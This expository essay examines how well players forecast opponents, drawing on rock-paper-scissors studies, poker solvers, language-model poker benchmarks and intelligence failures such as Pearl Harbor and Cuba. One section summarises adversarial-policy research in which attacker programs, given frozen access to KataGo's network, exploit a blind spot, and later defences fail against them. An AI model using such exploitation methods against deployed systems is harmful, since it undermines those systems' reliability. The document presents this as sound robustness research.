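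Two people playing each other are closer to equal. In *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Brockbank and Vul had 58 fixed pairs play 300 rounds. Some players exploited their partners, but far less than the regularities in their partners' moves would have allowed. In *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, Batzilis and colleagues (2019) studied a much larger set of games from a Facebook app that showed players information about their opponent's past moves. Players used this information, and the more experienced ones used it better and won more often.

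### A case where general ability helped

Language models can be tested as forecasters without special training on their opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people from Brockbank and Vul's experiments with four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1. All of them played against the same 15 programs, some of which followed fixed patterns while others tracked the player's habits. The most capable models won more often than people and could beat programs with more complex patterns.

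To find out why, Wang and colleagues ran an automated search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program that best fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices used a more elaborate model of the opponent than the program that best fit people's. This is fairly good evidence that general ability can improve prediction when the players being compared have the same experience of an opponent.

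Memory may account for part of the lead, because a language model can usually reread the earlier rounds of a game, while people have to remember them. The opponents were also much simpler than the models. Any player who worked out an opponent's rule could exploit it fully, and none of the 15 opponents would have switched to random play in response.

### Opponents that model the player

An opponent is harder to beat when it considers what the player is trying to do. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) tested 39 animals from seven primate species, including lemurs, macaques, gorillas and chimpanzees. A familiar zookeeper hid fruit in one hand, and the animal got the fruit if it chose that hand. One of three programs chose the hand for the keeper. The first used the same hand 65% of the time. The other two were the zero-order and first-order theory-of-mind agents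 from Devaine's simulations, which used the animal's past choices to predict its next one and chose the other hand.

The animals won against the biased program and tended to lose against both learners. In an earlier experiment, human adults beat both learners. This difference between humans and animals fits the idea that general ability helps, but the differences among the animals do not, because species with larger brains did worse on average. Devaine and colleagues suggest that some animals may have taken the keeper for a partner who wanted to feed them. Repeating a choice would make sense with such a partner, but it helps a competitor.

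People can make a similar mistake. In *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020) had 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults play against programs of this kind, including a second-order one. The researchers told participants that they were playing hide-and-seek against another person in half the games and gambling on slot machines in the other half. The programs and feedback were the same in both.

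The non-autistic adults lost to the first- and second-order programs when they thought they were gambling, but not when they thought they were playing a competitor. They had the same ability and the same record of play both times, so the difference came from believing that somebody wanted to outwit them. The autistic adults lost to these programs either way, but did better than the non-autistic adults against the zero-order program. Neither group was better at predicting opponents in general.

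Chimpanzees did better than two groups of people by a different measure, how closely their choices matched equilibrium. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played inspection games, which resemble matching pennies except that a win can be worth more on one side than on the other. The chimpanzees chose each side about as often as equilibrium predicts.

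This doesn't necessarily make them better forecasters, or even hard to predict. A player who strictly alternates between heads and tails shows each half the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. The right overall frequencies are therefore compatible with the losses of Devaine's animals to programs that learned from their choices.

### Predicting a machine instead of a person

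The chess results show most clearly that data on how people behave can help prediction more than a large advantage in strength. Wang's results show that ability still matters when the data are equal. But nearly all these studies test how well a program predicts people, or how well people predict a simple program. Human players have stable habits, and most of those in the studies did not know that a program would try to predict their moves. A near-equal machine could look for patterns in its own past play and avoid them, or randomise its moves.

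Shannon and Hagelbarger eventually connected their machines and let them play each other for a few hours, a rare contest between near-equals. Hagelbarger's larger machine needed more evidence before it acted on a pattern. Shannon's revised its predictions faster and won about 55% of the rounds.

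## What do poker programs and other hidden-information game AIs show?

Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines won by finding habits in their opponents' choices. The programs that beat the best poker players instead look for a strategy that an opponent cannot exploit. They do this by playing against themselves, usually without any data on the people they will face.

### Learning from regret

In a card game, the right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played the others. Someone who bets only with strong cards reveals that her hand is strong whenever she bets, so she has to bet with some weak cards too. Regret minimisation is a way of working out how often she should do this.

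A player's *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned than what she did. Suppose she shows rock in rock-paper-scissors and her opponent shows paper. She loses 1, paper would have drawn and scissors would have won 1, so her regret is 1 for paper, 2 for scissors and 0 for rock. She keeps a running total $R_T(a)$ for each action *a* over *T* rounds, and in the next round plays each action with probability

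$$x_{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_T(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),\,0)}$$

Here that means playing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. If she then plays scissors and loses to rock, her totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and her next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended this to games with many decisions and hidden cards. Their method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, goes as follows:

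1. The program starts by giving every action equal probability at every decision point. A decision point is everything a player can see at that moment, such as her own card and the bets so far.
2. It plays both sides. At each decision point, it works out what each action would earn on average if both sides otherwise kept to their current strategies.
3. It calculates the regret for each action and weights it by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices were to lead there.
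4. It adds these regrets to the running totals and resets the probabilities with the formula above.
5. It repeats this many times and averages the strategies it has used.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy approaches equilibrium, even though the latest strategy may keep swinging back and forth. If each side's average regret, meaning how much more it would have won per game with the best fixed strategy, is at most ε, then neither side can gain more than 2ε per game by departing from the average strategies. The guaranteed limit on average regret shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving the limit takes four times as many repetitions.

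At no point does the program estimate what a particular rival will do. It only ever learns to cope with itself.

### Poker with three cards

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. If she bets, the second player calls or folds. If she checks, he checks or bets one chip, and if he bets, she calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

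Most decisions are easy. Nobody should call with a jack or fold a king. After a check, the second player should bet with a king. He should not bet with a queen, because the first player will fold a jack and call with a king. The difficult decisions are how often the second player should bluff with a jack and how often the first player should call with a queen.

Suppose he bluffs with probability *b*, and she has checked a queen and now faces a bet. Folding costs her the chip she has already put in. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so the two are equally good when

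$$\frac{2b - 2}{1 + b} = -1, \qquad \text{which gives } b = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Similarly, he has nothing to gain or lose by bluffing if she calls with a queen a third of the time. (This assumes that she always checks at first, which is the simplest of her equilibrium strategies. In others she sometimes bluffs with a jack herself.)

If she does bet first, he folds a jack, calls with a king and calls with a queen a third of the time. Now suppose she knows all these probabilities. Her average results against him, with the best possible play after a check, are:

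| Her card | If she checks | If she bets |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |

If she takes the better option each time, she averages (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 of a chip per hand. That is the value of the game to the first player, so knowing his strategy does not improve her result. When she holds a queen and he bets, she knows there is exactly a one in four chance that he has a jack. But calling then loses her one chip on average, the same as folding.

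She can still do worse than −1/18 by betting her queens, which loses her an extra 1/6 of a chip each time. A player who understands the game better will therefore beat one who makes such errors, even if neither can predict the other's next move.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Full-size poker is far too large to solve this way. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five shared ones and can bet any amount up to all her chips. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of the two-player game against four leading professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

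Libratus first used regret minimisation to compute a strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as identical. During play, it solved the rest of the current hand in finer detail. Each night it found bet sizes the four professionals had used that its strategy did not cover well, and computed equilibrium responses to the most important ones. This fixed weaknesses in its own play without predicting what any of the professionals would do.

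Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus (2019), played six-player Hold'em. Over 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals, it won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. It too did not adjust to its opponents' tendencies, but kept to a strategy learned from self-play. With more than two players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees a player against losses, so the theory did not imply that Pluribus would succeed.

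*StratFormer* (2026), which proposes an adaptive alternative, describes programs built on regret minimisation as playing the same fixed strategy against every opponent. These programs also needed a lot of computing. Libratus used over 15 million core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), according to Li, Wang and Huang's *PokerSkill* (2026).

### Better than the best, but by how much?

Later programs have beaten the best people at games that hide much more than two cards. Under the Elo formula, their results against individual champions correspond to these rating leads:

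| Game | Opponent | Program's record | Score | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | 85% | 300 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player on chess.com | 16 wins, 4 losses | 80% | 240 |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 189 wins, 67 losses | 74% | 180 |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 32 wins, 18 losses | 64% | 100 |

The first two matches were short, and a score of 16 to 4 is compatible with a true winning rate from about 56% to 94%. All four results measure payoff advantage. How much of that advantage comes from prediction depends on how the programs work.

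In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2026), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues present Ataraxos, a Stratego program they trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars. One of its neural networks predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. They trained that network on games Ataraxos had played against itself, so it makes its predictions as if every opponent played like Ataraxos.

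Ataraxos did not adapt to Niemeijer, so only he could learn from earlier games. Sokota and colleagues told him this in advance, spread the 20 games over three weeks and paid him $100 for each win, so he had the time and incentive to find a weakness. He still lost by a margin that top human players never achieve against each other.

In Fog of War chess, a player sees only the squares her pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. It samples a few hundred of them uniformly, builds a tree of possible continuations and uses a form of regret minimisation to find an approximate equilibrium. The sampling does not account for which positions this opponent is more likely to have chosen. Zhang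 and Sandholm suggest adding a model of the opponent's behaviour as a future improvement.

Obscuro also limits how deeply it reasons about what each side knows. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, both reached after only two moves per player, that are linked by nine levels of "I think that you think". Earlier methods would have had to trace the whole chain. Obscuro drops a position as soon as it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This could in theory lead to a mistake, but the program still beat the world's top player. De Weerd's simulated rivals also gained little from reasoning beyond the second order, though in much smaller games.

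Zhang and Sandholm came close to testing near-peers when they matched Obscuro against copies of itself with half the thinking time, over 10,000 games for each comparison. At the fastest speeds, the copy with twice the time scored about 56%, an advantage of 45 Elo points. Beyond two seconds a move, it scored only about 52%, or 16 points. A single doubling therefore gave a small advantage, but the eight doublings from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, a 256-fold increase, add up to a clear one of about 240 points, the same as Obscuro's lead over the top human.

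Playing knowledge mattered more than one might expect in a game about hidden information. Obscuro judges positions with Stockfish's evaluation function, and it scored 82% against a version in which Zhang and Sandholm had replaced that function with a crude count of pieces and visible squares. Randomness mattered less. Obscuro normally chooses at random among at most three moves, and often has only one to choose from. It scored 70% against a version without this limit, probably because the rarer moves in an approximate equilibrium are often mistakes. But neither version looked for patterns in the other's play, so the test would not show how much being predictable hurts.

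The program for Generals.io, an online war game on a partly hidden map, does infer things about its opponent during a game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) give it the history of the opponent's total army and territory, which both players can see on a scoreboard. They also found a part of its network that seems to track the opponent's hidden base. In self-play games, after the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part identified the right patch of the map on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

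That is real skill at inferring what an opponent has hidden, but it comes from the rules and from millions of self-play positions. The program's only input is the current game, and Straka and colleagues did not change the network during the two-month trial. Judging by its design, the program therefore had no more information about Mithraaaa after 250 games than at the start.

### What it costs to exploit an opponent

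All these programs win less than they could against weak players. For example, someone who never bluffs at Kuhn poker is easy to predict, but the equilibrium strategy does not change to take advantage of this. *Opponent modelling* means estimating a particular player's habits from past play in order to exploit them. However, any strategy adjusted to one opponent's habits also has predictable patterns that another player could exploit.

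Suppose the second player never bluffs with a jack but otherwise plays the equilibrium. The first player's equilibrium strategy still averages −1/18 of a chip per hand against him. If she folds every queen when he bets, she loses less to his kings and her average rises to 0, a gain of 1/18 over equilibrium. But if he notices and starts bluffing with every jack, her average falls to −1/6, which is 1/9 worse than equilibrium. Folding every queen therefore helps her only if he sticks to his no-bluff strategy in more than two thirds of hands. He might also avoid bluffing for a while on purpose, to teach her to fold.

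In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called a *restricted Nash response*. The program computes an equilibrium of an altered game in which the opponent follows the program's model of him with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as he can. With *p* = 0 the program plays the ordinary equilibrium, and with *p* = 1 a best response to the model. In the Kuhn example, it can keep to its equilibrium strategy until *p* reaches two thirds, and above that it folds every queen. In larger games the transition is more gradual. Johanson and his colleagues found that in Hold'em, giving up a small part of the possible gain made the program much harder to exploit. A pure best response to one opponent tended to do badly against others.

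Choosing *p* means judging how far to trust the model. A near-equal opponent who watches for changes in one's play would justify a lower *p* than a careless opponent with the same record.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked whether a player can exploit an opponent without risking an average payoff below the value of the game. Their answer depends on *gifts*, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's average payoff even against equilibrium play. A player can track how much she has gained on average from these mistakes and depart from equilibrium only as far as that total would cover her losses in the worst case. If the opponent was setting a trap, she then loses no more on average than he had already given her.

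His missing bluffs are not a gift, because with a jack he loses one chip on average whether he bluffs or not. But suppose he also bets a queen after she checks. Against her equilibrium strategy this averages −1/2 for him, whereas checking would have averaged 0, so he has given her half a chip. If the players show their cards after each hand, she can see the mistake and add it to her account. Folding every queen risks at most 1/9 of a chip per hand, so she can now afford it for four hands even if he starts bluffing immediately. (When cards stay hidden, she has to assume that he held whichever card makes his play least mistaken, and the account grows more slowly.)

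Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies contain no gifts, since every action earns the same against a player who randomises correctly. No player can safely exploit an opponent in those games, however well she predicts him. In poker, better opponents make fewer gifts. A near-equal opponent's remaining errors will tend to be actions taken at the wrong frequency, like the missing bluffs, and a player can profit from those only by taking a risk.

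Some recent programs learn when to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that looks for weaknesses in the history of many hands. The program won significantly more against several kinds of hand-written flawed player and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. None of those flawed players was a rival of similar ability trying to model the program in return.

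### Language models at the poker table

Researchers can use general-purpose language models to test whether broad ability, as opposed to training on one game, helps in poker. Provost and colleagues had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates equilibrium play. They adjusted the results for luck.

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
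|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 |
| Folding every hand | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| Choosing at random | 284.9 |

OpenAI's models cut their losses from 136 to 16 in less than three years, so greater general ability clearly went with better results. Better forecasting of the opponent cannot explain the improvement, because the models played each hand with no record of earlier ones. GTO Wizard AI did not adapt either, so, as Provost and colleagues point out, the benchmark detects only choices that lose against perfect play, and misses sound choices made too often or too rarely.

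The models chose actions at the wrong frequencies. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could infer what it held from a second raise. GPT-5.3 also misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands.

Expert advice helped more than a new model version did. GPT-5.5 with ordinary instructions lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program. Li and colleagues' *PokerSkill* system gave it relevant rules written by experienced players for each decision, which cut the loss to 5.7 without changing the model's general intelligence.

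To learn about a particular opponent, a model needs a record of that opponent's play. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) was designed to provide one. Ten models played each other in pairs for a total of 900,000 hands, in blocks of 100. Within a block, each model could reread every earlier hand, including both players' private cards. Each pair also played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats the second time to reduce the effect of luck.

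GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and had a winning record against all nine other models, taking between 57% and 76% of matches. Grok 4 came third at 27.1, but had a winning record against only three opponents. Much of its profit came from weak opponents, such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. An aggressive style that exploits weak players may therefore gain little against equals. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59% of matches.

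A model could earn these totals by playing soundly from the first hand, without adapting. If the models were adapting, their winnings would grow between the start and the end of a block, and the stronger models' winnings would grow faster. Strength at other games also didn't reliably carry over to poker. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the models at chess and at Werewolf, a game of deception and discussion, but lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker.

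Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to measure poker skills separately in *Poker Arena*. Seven language models played 50 short tournaments at one table, and the researchers scored each model on nine abilities, including bluffing and reading opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips but ranked only fifth by average score. Grok 4 scored highest for reading opponents and came second in chips. However, that score depends partly on other language models' opinions of the player's written reasoning, not on whether its forecasts came true. With 1,000 hands in total, luck could also account for a good deal of the ranking.

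Singla and colleagues also tested whether notes from an earlier session helped. With them, GPT-5.4 won 115 more chips per session, Kimi K2 lost 109 more and Claude lost 43 more. Each comparison used ten sessions, so all three differences could be due to chance. The models knew their opponents only by aliases the system assigned for each session, so the notes may have done little to help them recognise anyone.

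Memory within a long session seems to matter more. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that language models playing Hold'em built detailed models of their opponents, and based deceptions on them, only when they had persistent memory. Without it, they showed no sign of modelling opponents. Language models without poker expertise reasoned about others as deeply but deceived them less precisely. The memory result fits the results from rock-paper-scissors, where capable language models exploited opponents that followed patterns, and it suggests that a model needs an accessible record to use whatever ability it has.

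Profits against flawed opponents are weaker evidence of adaptation than they look. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older language models on two simpler forms of poker. In Leduc Hold'em, a game with a six-card deck, the equilibrium program beat all of them. GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips over 100 games against two programs that do not play equilibrium, and Lin and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models can exploit such opponents. But a player who only avoids bad mistakes will also win chips from opponents who make them. Among three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, average losses fell from 135.5 chips to 73 and then to 9.1 as the models grew, which sounder play would explain as well as adaptation would.

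Stronger models play better poker, but there is little direct evidence that they adapt better to a particular opponent. All of these models predate the strongest ones now available.

### Beating a stronger program at Go

The clearest case of a program beating a stronger one by predicting it comes from Go, which has no hidden information. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

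The attackers are not good at Go. One of the researchers, an amateur, easily beat one. The most successful attacker lets KataGo form a circle of stones around another group. KataGo wrongly treats the circle as safe until it is too late to save it. Another researcher, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help after studying the method.

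KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained, so the attacker could play it millions of times without KataGo learning anything. The attacker could also consult KataGo's network while planning to see which moves KataGo was likely to make. A rival normally has neither advantage, and the information they gave the attacker replaced nearly all the skill it would otherwise have needed.

Niemeijer also faced a fixed opponent, but he had 20 games and no access to its network. His defeat shows that Ataraxos has no weakness a champion can find in three weeks, though a program with KataGo-style access to the network might still find one.

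Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. In the second, the researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then retrained the defender against it. In the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the original attackers, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on the circle.

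## Why have capable intelligence services misjudged their rivals?

The programs that beat KataGo had access to its network. Intelligence services seek similar access to rival governments by intercepting messages, photographing bases and recruiting officials. Their analysts also try to work out what a rival will do next, so a success or failure can come from the information collected, the analysts' reasoning, or both.

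### Reading Japan's messages before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft made a surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote the standard account of the failure, *Pearl Harbor* (1962). In 1965 she compared the failure with the Cuban missile crisis in an essay that the CIA reprinted in a training volume, *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967).

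The United States had plenty of information. Its codebreakers read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, often before the intended recipients did. The Navy tracked Japanese ships by their radio call signs, and observers watched the ports of China and Southeast Asia. American officials knew war was close, but most signs pointed to a Japanese advance south or into Siberia.

Wohlstetter calls a clue that points to the rival's real intention a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading clues around it *noise*. Signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows what to look for. In the week before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the fleet's commander and his staff checked seven reports of Japanese submarines nearby, all of them false. Japan also created noise by giving shore leave to many sailors and issuing false war plans to its own commanders.

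American intelligence on Japan also had large gaps. Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the attack, so the Americans could not learn of it by reading their messages. The Japanese navy changed its call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the Americans had not worked out the new ones by 7 December. They also did not know that Japan had fitted its torpedoes with fins for use in shallow harbours.

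In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for a CIA journal, Northridge puts more of the blame on faulty reasoning. Foreign officers had watched Japan's army and air force fight well in China, but many Americans still believed that Japanese industry made only shoddy goods, that Japanese pilots had poor eyesight, and that such a well-mannered people would not attack.

Northridge describes an American professor who, on the evening of 5 December, told an audience that Japan would probably attack that weekend and raid Hawaii. He had no access to secrets and relied on newspapers and his experience of living in Asia. His forecast was striking, but many people were guessing about Japan that week. At a conference the same weekend, diplomats, journalists and regional experts agreed that the United States was unlikely to be drawn into a Pacific war.

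### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba. US intelligence agencies concluded in a special estimate, completed on 19 September, that the Soviet leaders mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack (CIA, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, 1962). The analysts also considered medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They thought the missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they considered a submarine base more likely because sending missiles would be inconsistent with past Soviet behaviour.

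The first missiles had in fact landed about eleven days earlier. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, who headed the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He says that his staff had no evidence of the missiles when they finished. People in Cuba supplied more than a thousand reports in the six months before photographs revealed the missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that might relate to offensive weapons, and Kent thought that at most three should have caught anyone's attention. None of the three had arrived by 19 September. Refugees had been reporting missiles for a year and a half, and aerial photographs had repeatedly shown that those reports were wrong.

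Simple arithmetic shows how little a somewhat better analyst could do with such material. Suppose that three reports in a thousand are true, and that an analyst takes seriously 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. He ends up with about 50 false reports and fewer than three true ones, so only one in twenty of the reports he takes seriously is true. If a colleague is twice as good at rejecting false reports, one in ten of hers is true. (Analysts can do better by combining reports, as they eventually did in October.)

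Without direct evidence, the analysts asked whether putting missiles in Cuba would make sense for the Soviet leaders. They reviewed how cautious those leaders had been in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Castro. They assumed that the Soviet leaders knew about this anger and would therefore find the move far too risky. Kent explained the failure by writing that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He wrote that if a rival's move looks suicidal and there is no hard evidence that it is coming, an analyst will probably get it wrong every time.

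### Whose estimate of the risk?

Kent's explanation can be put more exactly. Suppose the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gains *G* if the missiles stay in Cuba and loses *L* if the Americans force him to remove them. If he thinks the chance of being forced out is *p*, sending them is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If Khrushchev would lose four times as much from failure as he would gain from success, he should send the missiles only if the chance of failure, *p*, is below 20%. Suppose the true chance is 80%. An analyst who knows this, and assumes Khrushchev knows it too, will confidently predict that he won't send them. But Khrushchev acts on his own estimate, and if that is 10%, he will send them.

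The analyst therefore has to forecast what the rival believes about the analyst's own side. Knowing that side well can make this harder, because facts that are obvious in Washington may not be obvious in Moscow. The game theorists who chose 0 in the guessing game made a similar mistake about their colleagues.

Kent suspected that the Soviet leaders had seen weakness in how the United States handled the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and Laos. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a CIA review of Kent's article, Smith (2007) writes instead that Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive and that he feared losing Cuba to an invasion. In Smith's account, Khrushchev calculated that once the missiles were ready to fire, the Americans would not dare to act against them.

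That plan depended on secrecy. Heitchue (2022) describes how the Soviet planners told only those who needed to know about the operation and took extreme measures to hide the deployment. If Khrushchev expected to finish before the Americans noticed, the plan was less reckless than it looked to Kent's staff. Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, but the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. So, given what he wanted, he may not have made a mistake.

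Smith's main criticism is that nobody seems to have tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. The analysts' model of a Soviet leader was, in effect, a Western decision-maker who spoke Russian. Kent would have resented this, since he called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of estimating. But knowing the rule did not ensure that his staff could follow it. (He also had little faith in teams that act out the enemy's part. One such team included former Communists, who produced flawless Marxist solutions that he thought no real Soviet leader would have looked at.)

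The director of the CIA, John McCone, did predict the missiles. On 10 August he told a group of senior officials that the Soviet Union would take the risk, and he did not change his mind when Kent disagreed or when the early photographs showed no sign of them. He reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba must be there to protect something important. He had much the same evidence as Kent's staff, so he seems to have reasoned better. But this is only one forecast, and a person who always expects the boldest move will predict every bold move but also raise many false alarms. Kent rejected "worst case" estimates because leaders either stop listening to them or get frightened and choose badly.

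Khrushchev did no better at predicting the Americans, who responded with a naval blockade and a worldwide military alert. Wohlstetter sees the same pattern in 1941, when the Americans underestimated the risks Japan would take and Japan underestimated how hard the Americans would fight. Each side misjudged the other, so it is hard to say that either was better at prediction.

### Israel in October 1973

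On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept".

Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that Israel had ample evidence that an attack was coming but interpreted it to fit existing assumptions. Analysts thought the troop movements were an exercise. American intelligence accepted this view and repeated it to Israel, where it looked like independent confirmation.

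The concept had a reasonable basis, because Egypt was too weak to defeat Israel. But its president, Anwar Sadat, planned only a limited advance across the Suez Canal to break a diplomatic deadlock. As in the Cuban case, the analysts had asked whether the move made sense given the aims they imagined their rival had. The night before the attack, a highly placed Egyptian source correctly warned Israel that war would begin the next day, but that left too little time to mobilise fully.

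In a 1977 article on the 1973 war, the strategy scholar Michael Handel summed up his pessimistic conclusions in five paradoxes. One is that a correct warning can look false because the response to it deters the attack. In May 1973, five months before the war, Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack. Israel called up some of its reserves, and no attack came. The call-up may have deterred Egypt, or Egypt may not have intended to attack. Either way, the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely, seemed to have been right, which made his judgment harder to challenge in October.

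### Israel in October 2023

Another of Handel's paradoxes begins "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems". The victim does not prepare for a risky attack because it considers one unlikely, and this makes the attack less risky. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies this paradox to the attack that the Palestinian group Hamas launched from Gaza on 7 October 2023. About 4,000 attackers broke through the border in some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

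According to Wirtz, Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan for at least a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan, and soldiers who monitored the border reported rehearsals for breaching the fence. Officers believed that the plan and the training were real, but thought Hamas could not carry out such an attack. Days before it happened, they judged that Hamas could break through in only a few places.

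They were judging the plan against an army that was ready for it. Hamas would indeed have lost to an alert Israeli army. But because officers dismissed the plan, the army was not alert, and units on the border were at half strength for a religious holiday. (Wirtz notes that a complete record is years away, and that it is unclear whether civilian leaders ever saw the plan.)

Israel's access to Hamas's communications also helped Hamas deceive it. Hamas arranged its October 2023 attack through couriers and secure landlines, while its members used channels that Israel had penetrated to talk about not renewing the fighting. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel in Israeli intelligence, argues in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute that deception succeeds when it reinforces what the victim already believes. Israeli analysts already believed that Hamas preferred economic improvement to war.

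### Surprise between perfect reasoners

A small game shows why some surprise attacks would succeed even if nobody reasoned badly. Each month an attacker decides whether to attack, and a defender decides whether to pay for a state of alert. The numbers are invented, and the attacker's payoff comes first:

| | Defender on alert | Defender not on alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −4, −1 | 1, −20 |
| No attack | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

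The attacker would always attack if the defender were never on alert, and never attack if the defender were always on alert, which would make the alerts a waste. So, as in matching pennies, both sides have to choose at random. The defender does equally well with either choice when the chance of an attack is 5%, since 5% of 20 equals the defender's loss from an alert, and so does the attacker when the chance of an alert is 20%, since (0.2 × −4) + (0.8 × 1) is zero.

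In equilibrium, therefore, an attack comes in one month out of twenty, and the defender is unprepared for 80% of attacks. A historian who studied only the attacks would see a defender who was wrong four times out of five, although no amount of extra intelligence would have helped. A reliable view of the attacker's preparations would help, because the defender could then go on alert only when it needed to. This argument cannot excuse Israel's failure in 2023, because Israel had such a view and discounted it.

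### How often does deception work?

In *Stratagem* (1969), the American researcher Barton Whaley collected more than 100 cases from wars between 1914 and 1968 and examined how often deception and surprise occurred together. Later writers have often relied on his data to argue that deception usually succeeds.

However, only six of his cases were already labelled as deception, and he had to find the rest. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for signs of deception whenever a source reported surprise. Searching this way makes deception look more effective than it is.

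Suppose that 100 of 200 attacks achieved surprise, and that the attacker tried deception in 50 of those and in 50 of the rest. Deception then made no difference to the rate of surprise. If a researcher finds 90% of the deceptions in the attacks that achieved surprise but only 30% of those in the attacks that didn't, he will count 45 successful deceptions and 15 unsuccessful ones, a success rate of 75%. Among the 140 attacks where he found no deception, the rate of surprise will be only 39%.

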